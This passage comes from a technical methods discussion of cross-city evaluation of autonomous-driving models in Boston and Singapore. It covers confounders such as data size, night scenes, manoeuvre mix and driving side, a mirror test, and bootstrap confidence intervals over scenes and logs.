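Boston has over 50% more prediction training samples than Singapore, which may explain about a third of SHIFT's asymmetry. In an extreme case, a better training set can make a foreign model beat the local one. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on recordings from Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California, where traffic also keeps right. They report brier-minFDE (lower is better), which is minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to its best path.

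| Trained in | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Sunnyvale | 2.42 | 1.35 |

The model trained on Stuttgart data did slightly better in Sunnyvale than the model trained on Sunnyvale data. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the Stuttgart data being larger and more diverse, but they did not repeat the test with equal amounts of data, so it is unclear whether size or diversity mattered.

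A large training set can also hide a gap. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) trained the small predictor AutoBot on 1.8 million samples from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on nuScenes. It scored 3.73, while a version trained on the 32,000 nuScenes samples scored 3.36, a gap of 0.37. When both versions had 30,000 training samples, they scored 4.42 and 3.38, a gap of 1.04, so the extra Waymo data had hidden nearly two thirds of the gap.

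Training on equal numbers of whole scenes and samples from each city controls for size, but it does not make the two sets equally varied. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) sorted about 120 hours of nuPlan driving from each city by situation. Each combination of situations occurred more than 2,000 times on average in the Singapore data and fewer than 1,000 times in the Boston data, although Boston had more cases of a vehicle driving ahead. A stricter control would draw the same number of samples per situation from each city.

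### Night and rain

Most of the night scenes are in Singapore. *PreSight* counts 99 night scenes in the labelled data. At least 66 are in Singapore, and the other 33 are in Boston or the Singapore district of Queenstown. Night scenes are therefore between 17% and 26% of Singapore's 383 labelled scenes, and at most 7% of Boston's 467. Each scene has a written description, so counting the descriptions that mention night at each location would show whether Boston has any.

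Camera detectors do much worse at night. Caesar and colleagues found that two of them had a 55% and a 58% lower mAP at night than on the whole validation set, in relative terms. The lidar detector PointPillars had a 36% lower mAP.

Treating mAP as a simple average over scenes, which is not quite correct, gives a rough estimate of how night scenes affect a city's score. If 11.6% of scenes are at night and score 0.45 times the overall average, daytime scenes must score about 1.07 times the average. A Singapore set with 17 to 26% night scenes would then score 4 to 9% below the average because of darkness alone. The two camera detectors scored 6% and 8% lower in Singapore. Caesar and colleagues suggest that objects look different there and that the classes occur in different proportions, but night could account for the whole difference. For PointPillars, the same calculation predicts a drop of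 2 to 6%, and the measured drop was 1%.

Rain is a weaker explanation for a drop. It affects 19.4% of keyframes, but it lowered the detectors' mAP by at most 10%, and one detector scored slightly higher in the rain. Even if all the rain had fallen in one city, it could explain a difference of only about 5% between the two cities.

Using only dry daytime scenes in both training and testing controls for light and weather. Removing night scenes only from the test set would still leave the Singapore model with night training that the Boston model lacked. The restriction removes more scenes from Singapore than from Boston, so the training sets need to be made equal in size again. This control matters less for a predictor that takes only maps and tracks as input, because light and weather can affect its data only through how people drive and how accurately annotators label the scene.

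### The two recording cars

The nuScenes file names begin with a vehicle code, n008 for Boston and n015 for Singapore, so each city had its own car. If the cameras are mounted slightly differently on the two cars, a drop could come from that difference or from the change of city, and no selection of scenes can separate the two causes.

Researchers can check how much camera calibration differs between the cars. Caesar and colleagues updated the calibration about twice a week over six months, so each car has many calibration records. If the camera angles and focal lengths differ no more between the cars than they do from week to week on the same car, calibration is unlikely to explain much of a drop. If they differ more, researchers can warp the images from both cars to match a single virtual camera before training.

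### Turns and traffic

Turns are much harder to predict than straight driving, so more turns in a city's data raise a model's average error. Feng and colleagues scored the predictor MTR by manoeuvre on the nuScenes validation data. Its error (brier-minFDE) was 2.58 for vehicles going straight, 4.85 for left turns and 4.82 for right turns. If turns replaced straight driving in 10% of a test set, the average would rise by about 0.23 even if the model predicted each manoeuvre as well as before.

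A model can score worse in a new city simply because the mix of manoeuvres there is different. Comparing each manoeuvre separately, or giving the manoeuvres the same weight in both cities, removes this effect. Suppose a predictor has an error of 3 metres on straight roads and 8 metres on turns in both cities, but turns make up 20% of the samples in Boston and 40% in Singapore. Its average error is then 4 metres in Boston and 5 metres in Singapore. With turns weighted at 30% in both cities, both averages are 4.5 metres.

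It is better to match turns by whether they cross the oncoming lane than by the labels "left" and "right", because a right turn is short in Boston and wide in Singapore. Samples can also be matched by difficulty, which Feng and colleagues measure with a Kalman filter, a simple method that extends a vehicle's current motion into the future. The further the final position the filter predicts is from the true one, the more difficult the sample.

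Comparing a model from the other city with a local model on each manoeuvre can help test whether driving side caused the drop. If it did, the gap between the models should be large for turns into two-way streets and small for vehicles that simply follow their lane. A similar gap in both cases suggests another cause, such as different speeds.

Traffic density needs the same treatment. Samples can be grouped by the number of vehicles within, say, 30 metres, so that a quiet Singapore street is compared with a quiet Boston one.

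### Map labels

The maps of both cities have the same categories, but annotators may have drawn one city more accurately than the other. One check is to measure how far the recorded human drivers stray from the labelled lane centres on straight roads, and how often they seem to leave the drivable area. If these figures are much higher in one city, its map may be less accurate, although drivers can also leave their lane to avoid parked cars.

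A second check is to retrain the predictor in both cities with a simpler map that contains only the drivable area. The gap should shrink if it comes from differences in how annotators drew lane lines. But the simpler map also leaves out lane directions, so a gap caused by driving on opposite sides of the road could grow.

Small differences in map detail may not matter much. When Demmler and colleagues added speed limits, parking lanes and stop lines to their predictor's input, its brier-minFDE stayed between 1.29 and 1.30. An inaccurate lane line could hurt predictions more than a missing detail, so the check on human drivers is still needed.

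### Results by district

Traffic keeps left in all three Singapore districts, so a drop caused by driving side should appear in each of them. The Boston-trained SparseDrive had larger errors in all three than in Boston. Its errors were largest in Holland Village, but at least 32 of that district's roughly 85 labelled scenes are at night. Scoring only the daytime scenes would show whether the extra error there comes from the district or the darkness.

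### The mirror test

Most of these controls rule out a rival explanation, but a mirror test changes only the driving side. It reflects the map and all the vehicle paths from left to right, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic but keeps every distance, speed and lane width.

The crossroads with 3.5-metre lanes from the earlier example has its centre at (0, 0), with x pointing east and y pointing north. A car in Boston drives north in the eastern lane and makes the short right turn, which has a radius of 6.25 metres. The reflection replaces each point (x, y) with (−x, y).

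| Point on the turn | Boston | Heading | Mirrored | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.75, −8) | North | (−1.75, −8) | North |
| Middle | (3.58, −3.58) | North-east | (−3.58, −3.58) | North-west |
| End | (8, −1.75) | East | (−8, −1.75) | West |

The mirrored car starts in the western lane and ends in the southern lane of the western street. This is the short left turn a driver in Singapore would make. The path is 9.8 metres long and has the same radius in both versions, and only the direction of the curve differs.

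The program also has to reflect everything that depends on left and right. A heading θ, measured anticlockwise from east, becomes 180° − θ, and the turning rate changes sign. "Turn left" becomes "turn right", and a lane's left boundary becomes its right one. If a model chooses from a list of candidate paths, as CoverNet does, the list should contain the mirror image of every path, or the correct path may be missing.

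A Boston-trained model can then take four tests:

| Test | Driving side | Streets and drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Familiar | Boston |
| Mirrored Boston | New | Boston |
| Mirrored Singapore | Familiar | Singapore |
| Singapore | New | Singapore |

Suppose a model trained in Boston has an error of 4.8 metres in Singapore, where a locally trained model has an error of 4.2. If the Boston model's error falls to 4.3 metres in mirrored Singapore, the unfamiliar driving side explains most of the 0.6-metre gap. If it falls only to 4.7, most of the gap has another cause. The increase in error from Boston to mirrored Boston gives a second estimate, since it comes from driving side alone. The two estimates may differ because a new driving side may cause more trouble at unfamiliar junctions than at familiar ones.

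Two mistakes can spoil the test. Some training programs, including *LiOn-XA*'s, reflect samples at random to vary the data. A model trained this way has already been trained on both driving sides, so mirroring would have little effect. The reflection code may also contain an error. A model trained and tested on mirrored Boston should score about the same as one trained and tested on the original. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the mirrored data.

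The simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues seems to be the only published mirror test between these cities. Mirroring closed only a small part of the success-rate gap, but its effect on realism is harder to explain. When they mirrored Boston for the Singapore-trained policy, the policy's realism fell from 0.659 to 0.628, even though traffic now kept left as in its training data. That drop is about 70% as large as the original realism gap between this policy and the Boston-trained one. A fault in the mirrored maps could be the cause, and training and testing a policy on mirrored Boston would reveal it.

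Wang and colleagues did not test either policy in a mirrored version of its own city, so the effect of driving side alone is still unknown. Their mirror test may also underestimate this effect, because the same policy drove every moving car. In another experiment, the policy drove only one car while the others followed their recorded paths. Combining this setup with the mirror test would put a car on the wrong side of the road, facing oncoming traffic.

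The mirror test has been proposed for nuScenes trajectory predictors but not yet run. It should take little effort, since researchers can run it on models they have already trained and need only the labelled tracks and maps.

Camera images are harder to mirror convincingly than lidar points, which have coordinates and carry no readable text. Flipping an image reverses the writing on signs, shops and the road surface, so a drop on mirrored images could come from backwards letters instead of the driving side. nuScenes already blurs number plates, and researchers could blur other writing in both the original and mirrored images. The front-left and front-right cameras also have to swap places, as do the two rear side cameras, and the calibration has to be mirrored too.

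### A third city

Adding a second city with right-hand traffic shows how much performance drops when the driving side stays the same. Feng and colleagues did this with AutoBot, the predictor from their equal-size comparison. They used 10,000 samples from each city, taken from nuPlan rather than nuScenes. The scores are brier-minFDE, with six predicted paths per vehicle.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore | Average |
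|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1), where traffic keeps right, than in Singapore (3.4), where it keeps left. Pittsburgh's difficulty alone doesn't explain this, since the model trained there scored 2.4 in the same city. The Boston model's same-target gap, its score minus that of the model trained in the target city, was 1.7 in Pittsburgh and 1.3 in Singapore.

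Feng and colleagues note that the Singapore model has the worst average, and consider this unsurprising because only Singapore has left-hand traffic. Results from the American test cities give this explanation some support. The Singapore model's error was 0.8 higher than the Pittsburgh model's in Boston, and 0.8 higher than the Boston model's in Pittsburgh. But the Pittsburgh training set also seems to transfer much better than the Boston one, since the Pittsburgh model's gap in Boston was only 0.5, less than a third of the Boston model's gap in Pittsburgh.

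Averaging the gaps in both directions, as with SHIFT, reduces the effect of such differences. The average gap is 1.1 between Boston and Pittsburgh, 1.3 between Boston and Singapore, and about 1.95 between Pittsburgh and Singapore. Driving side may contribute to the gap between Boston and Singapore, but that gap is not good evidence of its effect, because the gap between Boston and Pittsburgh, both American cities, is nearly as large.

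The score may also hide some wrong-side predictions because the model is allowed six paths. The score's probability term penalizes them, but by at most 1.

Singapore is also the only city in the comparison where traffic drives on the left, so anything else unusual about it would look like an effect of driving side. Testing in a second city with left-hand traffic would help separate these explanations. If a model trained on Singapore data did well in that second city and badly in Boston and Pittsburgh, driving side would be a much more likely explanation.

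### Leaving out one city at a time

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, also used nuPlan, but fine-tuned an existing planner on three of its four cities at once and tested it in all four. They did this for each choice of held-out city, with three training runs each. The table gives the average lateral offset in metres. Lateral offset is the furthest the planned path gets sideways from the line of its starting lane within 8 seconds.

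| Test city | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without this city | Fine-tuned with this city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.17 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| Pittsburgh | 4.51 | 3.40 | 3.15–3.49 |
| Las Vegas | 1.86 | 1.34 | 1.25–1.42 |
| Singapore | 8.64 | 5.60 | 5.10–5.61 |

(The ranges cover the planners that left out one of the other cities.)

Li and colleagues interpret their results as showing almost lossless transfer among the American cities and partial transfer to Singapore. They base this on a single training run, in which the offset in Singapore was 5.93 metres without Singapore data and 5.30 to 5.41 metres with it. The three-run averages in the table don't support this interpretation. Fine-tuning without Singapore data achieved 93% of the average improvement achieved with it, and the corresponding figure for Pittsburgh is 92%.

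This does not show that the planner drives equally well on both sides of the road. Lateral offset doesn't measure error, because a car that turns correctly at a junction also moves far from the line of its starting lane. Singapore's figures may be higher only because more of its 50 test scenes contain turns. A planner can also get a low offset by barely moving. In another of the study's experiments, one method of adapting the planner reduced the offset, but the adapted planner covered only 12 metres in 8 seconds.

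In closed-loop simulation, fine-tuning made the planner worse in every held-out city. In Singapore, its driving score fell from 0.858 to 0.598 and its drivable-area compliance from 0.97 to 0.76. Li and colleagues kept Singapore out of the fine-tuning, but they don't specify which cities the original planner had trained on, so Singapore may not have been new to it.

The two nuPlan studies therefore measure different things. Feng and colleagues trained each predictor in a single city and measured its error against the paths that vehicles took. Li and colleagues started with a planner that already had some experience and measured how far the benefit of extra training in three cities carries over. Only the first study reports the gap between models trained in different cities when tested on the same city. Scoring Li and colleagues' planners against the human paths, and starting from a planner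 that had never trained on Singapore, would make the results easier to compare.

### Testing across datasets

Other public datasets cover many more cities, but switching datasets also changes the sensors, the labels and the choice of scenes. Cameras in different datasets have different focal lengths and positions, so the same car can have a different shape in the image. For trajectory prediction, Feng and colleagues had to make the formats uniform because the datasets differ in how much past movement they provide and how far apart their map points are. Argoverse 2 provides 5 seconds of past movement, nuScenes provides 2 seconds and Waymo provides 1 second.

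Even with 30,000 training samples from each dataset, AutoBot's average gap between Argoverse 2 and Waymo was still 1.5. That is larger than the gap of 1.3 between Boston and Singapore within nuPlan, even though Argoverse 2 and Waymo were both recorded only in American cities. The two figures come from different amounts of data and different scenes, but they suggest that changing datasets can matter as much as moving to another continent.

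Making the formats uniform can itself change the task. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) gave the predictor 5 seconds of past movement in both datasets. In the Waymo data, the input therefore often included the start of a difficult manoeuvre, which probably made prediction easier. They also note that the Waymo tracks contain less measurement noise.

Yao and colleagues were surprised by how differently their predictor transferred between Argoverse 2 and Waymo. When they trained it on Argoverse 2, its minADE₁ was 0.02 metres lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. When they trained it on Waymo, its minADE₁ was 0.64 metres higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo. They suspect that task difficulty and noise explain the difference, and comparing the models on the same dataset fits this. On Waymo, the predictor trained on Argoverse 2 had an error of 1.14 metres,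 against 0.82 for the one trained on Waymo. On Argoverse 2, the predictor trained on Waymo had an error of 1.46 metres, against 1.16 for the one trained on Argoverse 2. These gaps are 0.32 and 0.30 metres, so the asymmetry almost disappears.

Demmler and colleagues also compared their own recordings with Argoverse 2, and found a gap of 0.70 in brier-minFDE on their data and 0.32 on Argoverse 2. Their recordings include motorway driving at up to 150 km/h and many roundabouts, which are rare in Argoverse 2, and their maps divide lanes into segments differently. Because the datasets differ in these ways, the gaps can't be attributed to the difference between countries.

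Testing across datasets is more useful for checking whether a result from Boston and Singapore also holds elsewhere. Feng and colleagues trained the predictor Wayformer on the 1.8 million Waymo samples, all from right-hand traffic, and it scored 3.12 on nuScenes, compared with 3.06 for the version trained on nuScenes. Since 43% of the official nuScenes validation samples come from Singapore, the Waymo version may have predicted left-hand traffic fairly well, or it may have done badly there and offset that with better results in Boston. Scoring both versions separately in each city would show which explanation is right, without any further training.

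## Measuring the uncertainty of the result

A same-target gap of 0.20 metres could be partly luck. Retraining the same models or testing them on other scenes from the same streets would change it slightly. With two other cities, it might be far larger or disappear. Researchers can use nuScenes to estimate the effects of retraining and of the choice of scenes, but not of the choice of cities.

### Repeated training runs

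Training is partly random, for example in the order of the samples, so two runs with the same settings produce different models. Manas and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs, which reflect only this randomness. Fang and colleagues averaged three runs and did not report how much the results varied.

The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, and the uncertainty of their average can be calculated from it. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average. SHIFT's average error when transferring from Singapore to Boston is 4.97 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the interval is 4.80 to 5.14 metres. A similar calculation for SHIFT's 0.20-metre gap in Singapore gives 0.14 to 0.26 metres.

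All ten trained models were tested on the same scenes. If the Singapore validation scenes include a few junctions that are unusually hard for a model trained in Boston, all five Boston models will score lower there. More training runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix this problem. The other models in the SHIFT comparison also had positive gaps in Singapore, but they were scored on the same scenes, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they seem.

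### Samples from the same scene

The Singapore test has 3,903 prediction samples from about 73 scenes, an average of about 53 per scene. The validation part has 6,019 keyframes in 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene, so its 2,929 Singapore keyframes come from about 73 scenes. The training part gives a similar estimate. Its 12,435 Singapore keyframes amount to about 309 scenes, which leaves about 74 of Singapore's 383 labelled scenes for validation.

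Those 53 samples show the same street, traffic and lighting, and many follow the same vehicle. Two samples of one car taken half a second apart share 5.5 of their 6 seconds of future motion, so a model that wrongly predicts a turn in one will probably be wrong in the other too.

Suppose each sample's error has variance s², and the errors of any two samples from the same scene have correlation r. The sum of the m errors in a scene then has variance ms² + m(m − 1)rs². That is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance of a sum of independent errors, so n samples carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

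effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective size is n when r is 0 and the number of scenes when r is 1, because every sample in a scene then repeats the same information.

Assuming a correlation of r = 0.2, the Singapore test has an effective size of 3,903 / (1 + 52.5 × 0.2), or about 340. This result depends heavily on the assumed correlation. A value of 0.05 would give about 1,080, and 0.5 would give about 140. These figures would be lower if the scenes were unequal in size or if some had no prediction samples.

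Boston's 5,138 validation samples come from about 77 scenes. At the same correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 363 independent samples. Boston has 32% more samples than Singapore, but its effective sample size is only 7% larger. Taking more samples from the existing scenes barely helps, because the effective size for Singapore's 73 scenes cannot exceed 73 / 0.2, or 365.

The number of independent samples can determine whether a gap is distinguishable from chance. Suppose the difference in error between SHIFT's two versions has a standard deviation of 2 metres from sample to sample. With 3,903 independent samples, the standard error of the 0.20-metre gap would be 0.03 metres. With 340, it would be 0.11 metres, and the 95% interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.41 metres. The published figures don't include the spread between scenes, so we can't tell from them which standard error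 is closer to the truth.

### The bootstrap over scenes

A bootstrap avoids having to guess r. It builds many alternative test sets out of the existing one and records how much the result varies. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses one on the nuScenes validation scenes, and the same steps work for a same-target gap:

1. Save both models' errors on every test sample in the target city, with the identifier of its scene.
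2. Draw scenes at random until there are as many as in the real test set. Put each scene back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the samples of every drawn scene.
3. Score both models on the drawn scenes and subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences is the 95% interval.

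Scores such as IoU are calculated from all samples together, not averaged over them. *OccStress* (2025), a robustness test for models that forecast which space around a car will be occupied, adds up the counts of correct and incorrect predictions across the drawn scenes, then calculates IoU from the totals. A detection test should likewise recalculate mAP from all the boxes in the drawn scenes.

Both models need to be evaluated on the same drawn scenes because a difficult scene raises both errors, and the increase largely cancels in the difference. If each model's average error has a standard error of 0.25 metres, and the two averages have a correlation of 0.9 on shared scenes, the gap has a standard error of 0.11 metres. With separately drawn scenes, it would be 0.35 metres. A home-and-away comparison lacks this cancellation because no scene is in both cities, so its interval will usually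 be wider than that of the same-target gap.

The interval applies to the particular trained models tested. *SceneFactory-3D* (2026), which tests driving safety in simulated traffic, also runs a nested bootstrap. Each repetition draws both training runs and scenes, and scores every drawn run on the same set of scenes. The paper reports this alongside the plain spread between runs, because resampling four runs does not create new ones.

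Scenes may be too small a unit to resample. They are excerpts from longer recordings called logs, and the 850 labelled scenes in nuScenes come from only 68 logs, according to *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026). The paper studies when a car should run its object detector at a higher resolution. For one difference between two of its methods, resampling scenes gave an interval from −2.0 to −0.2 points, while resampling logs gave one from −2.3 to 0.0.

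It is not always necessary to resample units larger than a single scene or video. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict how videos continue, resampling whole videos captured nearly all of the dependence between trials. On nuScenes, it is worth running the bootstrap once over scenes and once over logs, and using logs if they give a clearly wider interval.

### Intervals for Boston and Singapore in NAVSIM

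Poh and colleagues resampled whole drives 2,000 times, using the same drives for both versions of a planner each time. The table shows each planner's extra loss at familiar places, in PDMS points, with the resulting intervals.

| Planner | Singapore (2,309 samples) | Boston (775 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 6.1 (3.9 to 8.9) | 5.3 (1.5 to 8.7) |
| LTF | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) | 7.6 (2.3 to 13.4) |
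| DrivoR | 3.7 (1.2 to 7.2) | 1.2 (−3.2 to 5.0) |
| Ego-MLP | −0.8 (−3.8 to 2.8) | −3.5 (−7.0 to −0.4) |

DrivoR's Boston interval includes both zero and effects larger than its Singapore average, so the data do not establish a difference between the cities.

Ego-MLP's Boston interval excludes zero, although the planner cannot recognise a place. One such result is not surprising, because Poh and colleagues calculated this effect for four planners in four cities, and about one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. A cross-city study that tests many models, metrics and manoeuvres will also find a few "significant" gaps by chance, so it should choose its main comparison beforehand.

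Poh and colleagues also show that the choice of drives adds more uncertainty than the choice of training runs. DiffusionDrive lost about 6 points overall on the disjoint split. The loss ranged from 5.4 to 6.6 points depending on which of its three runs per split they compared, while the interval over drives was 4.7 to 7.6. Reporting only the spread between runs would have understated the uncertainty by more than half.

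### Results that depend on a few drives

Even an interval that excludes zero can depend on a few drives. LTF unexpectedly improved by 2.8 points at unfamiliar places, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.8 points, and the improvement appeared in all nine pairings of training runs. Removing the roughly ten drives responsible for it reduced the improvement to 0.2 points.

Pham Cong and Luong found that running a detector at high resolution on every frame reduced the loss of a simulated braking system by 1.1% over the 850 nuScenes scenes, with an interval from −18.3% to 17.4%. When they removed the five scenes that helped most and the five that hurt most, the reduction was 7.7%, with an interval from 4.6% to 10.7%. The eight most influential scenes were all at night, and seven came from two logs.

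Removing scenes shows what the result depends on, but dropping inconvenient ones does not make the result more accurate. One simple way is to leave out one log at a time and report the smallest and largest gap between the cities. This check matters particularly for Singapore, which has most of the night scenes.

Pham Cong and Luong also tested whether their methods for picking the 20% of frames that would benefit most from higher resolution transfer between the cities. No method that learned from scenes in one city beat random selection in the other. One method did beat random selection when it learned from and was tested on Singapore scenes, by 19.6 points, but the interval ran from 0.3 to 48.8. Because the uncertainty is so large even within one city, the failures between cities are weak evidence that the methods don't transfer.

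### Collisions need many more scenes

Measuring the collision rate precisely takes many more plans than measuring the average L2 error, because every plan has an L2 error but few plans collide. If the standard deviation of the L2 errors equals their mean, 100 independent plans give a standard error of 10% of the mean. For a collision rate of 0.5%, the same relative precision requires about 100 collisions, which means about 20,000 independent plans.

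Holland Village has far fewer scenes. *PreSight*'s split includes at least 85 scenes from this district out of 850, so its proportional share of the 150 standard validation scenes would be about 15. The real number may differ, and can be counted from the metadata. Fifteen scenes supply about 600 plans, or 1,800 checks if a planner's collision rate averages checks at 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

Fang and colleagues reported that adaptation lowered the collision rate in Holland Village from 0.51% to 0.47%. If they used these 15 scenes, the rates correspond to about 9.2 and 8.5 collisions, a difference of less than one collision. The collisions may not all be separate mistakes, since three successive plans that each hit the same slow vehicle at all three moments would produce nine.

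If all nine collisions came from one scene, about 36% of bootstrap resamples would leave that scene out and have a collision rate of zero. The 95% interval would run from 0 to about 1.5%. The bootstrap works even less well for a planner with no collisions, because every resample would have a rate of zero. But if 18% of all such scenes led to a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 15 scenes.

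Researchers can avoid some of the shortage. They can test a planner trained only in Boston on all 383 labelled Singapore scenes instead of 73. For the local comparison, they can train several planners in Singapore, leaving a different part of the city out of each one's training, and score every scene with a planner that has not trained on its streets. They can also count near misses, as Poh and colleagues do by counting plans that pass within half a metre of another object. Near misses are more common than collisions, so they allow a more precise comparison, but they do not measure crashes directly.

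### Two cities make one pair

Everything so far concerns the gap between these parts of Boston and Singapore. An error bar for cities in general would require knowing how much the gap varies between pairs of cities. One pair isn't enough to estimate that variance, because the usual formula divides by the number of observations minus one, which here is zero.

Testing in both directions still gives only one pair of cities. The two gaps are not independent, because they are calculated from the same recordings and the same four sets of scores, one for each combination of training and test city. Even if they were independent, SHIFT's gaps of 0.20 and 0.70 metres would average 0.45 metres, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 3.6 metres.

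More recordings from Boston and Singapore cannot fix this either. In a simple model with K independent pairs of cities and N effective samples per pair,

variance of the average gap = (variance between pairs) / K + (variance between samples) / (K × N)

Increasing N shrinks only the second term. If the true gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres between pairs of cities, an unlimited number of scenes from one pair would still leave an uncertainty of 0.3 metres, while ten pairs would reduce it to about 0.1. The 0.3 is a made-up value, and data from one pair can't be used to measure the variation between pairs. Feng and colleagues' average gaps on nuPlan ranged from 1.1 to 1.95 for three pairs of cities, which suggests that the variation is not small.

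All the Boston recordings come from Seaport, so they can't be used to estimate how much results vary between Boston districts. The Singapore recordings cover three districts, which provide only a little information about variation within that city. The Boston-trained SparseDrive's L2 error averages 1.15 metres across those three districts, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.51 metres if they are treated as a random sample of districts, which they are not.

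An interval from a bootstrap over scenes indicates only how much the gap might change with other scenes from the same districts, chosen in the same way.

### What to report

*Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether driving models follow spoken-style instructions, lists the official nuScenes test set by district: 3,318 keyframes from Boston, and 1,894 from Queenstown and 796 from One-North in Singapore. There are none from Holland Village, which a single total for Singapore would not have shown.

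A cross-city result should come with:

- the split file, with the set that each scene or part of a scene belongs to
- the number of logs, scenes and samples in each set, by city and district
- all data from the target city that the model used, including maps, unlabelled recordings and pretrained weights
- the home and away scores of the models trained in each city
- the same-target gap in each direction
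- a 95% interval for each gap from a bootstrap over scenes or logs, and separately the number of training runs and their standard deviation
- the same scores, gaps and intervals for turns alone, with the number of scenes that contain them
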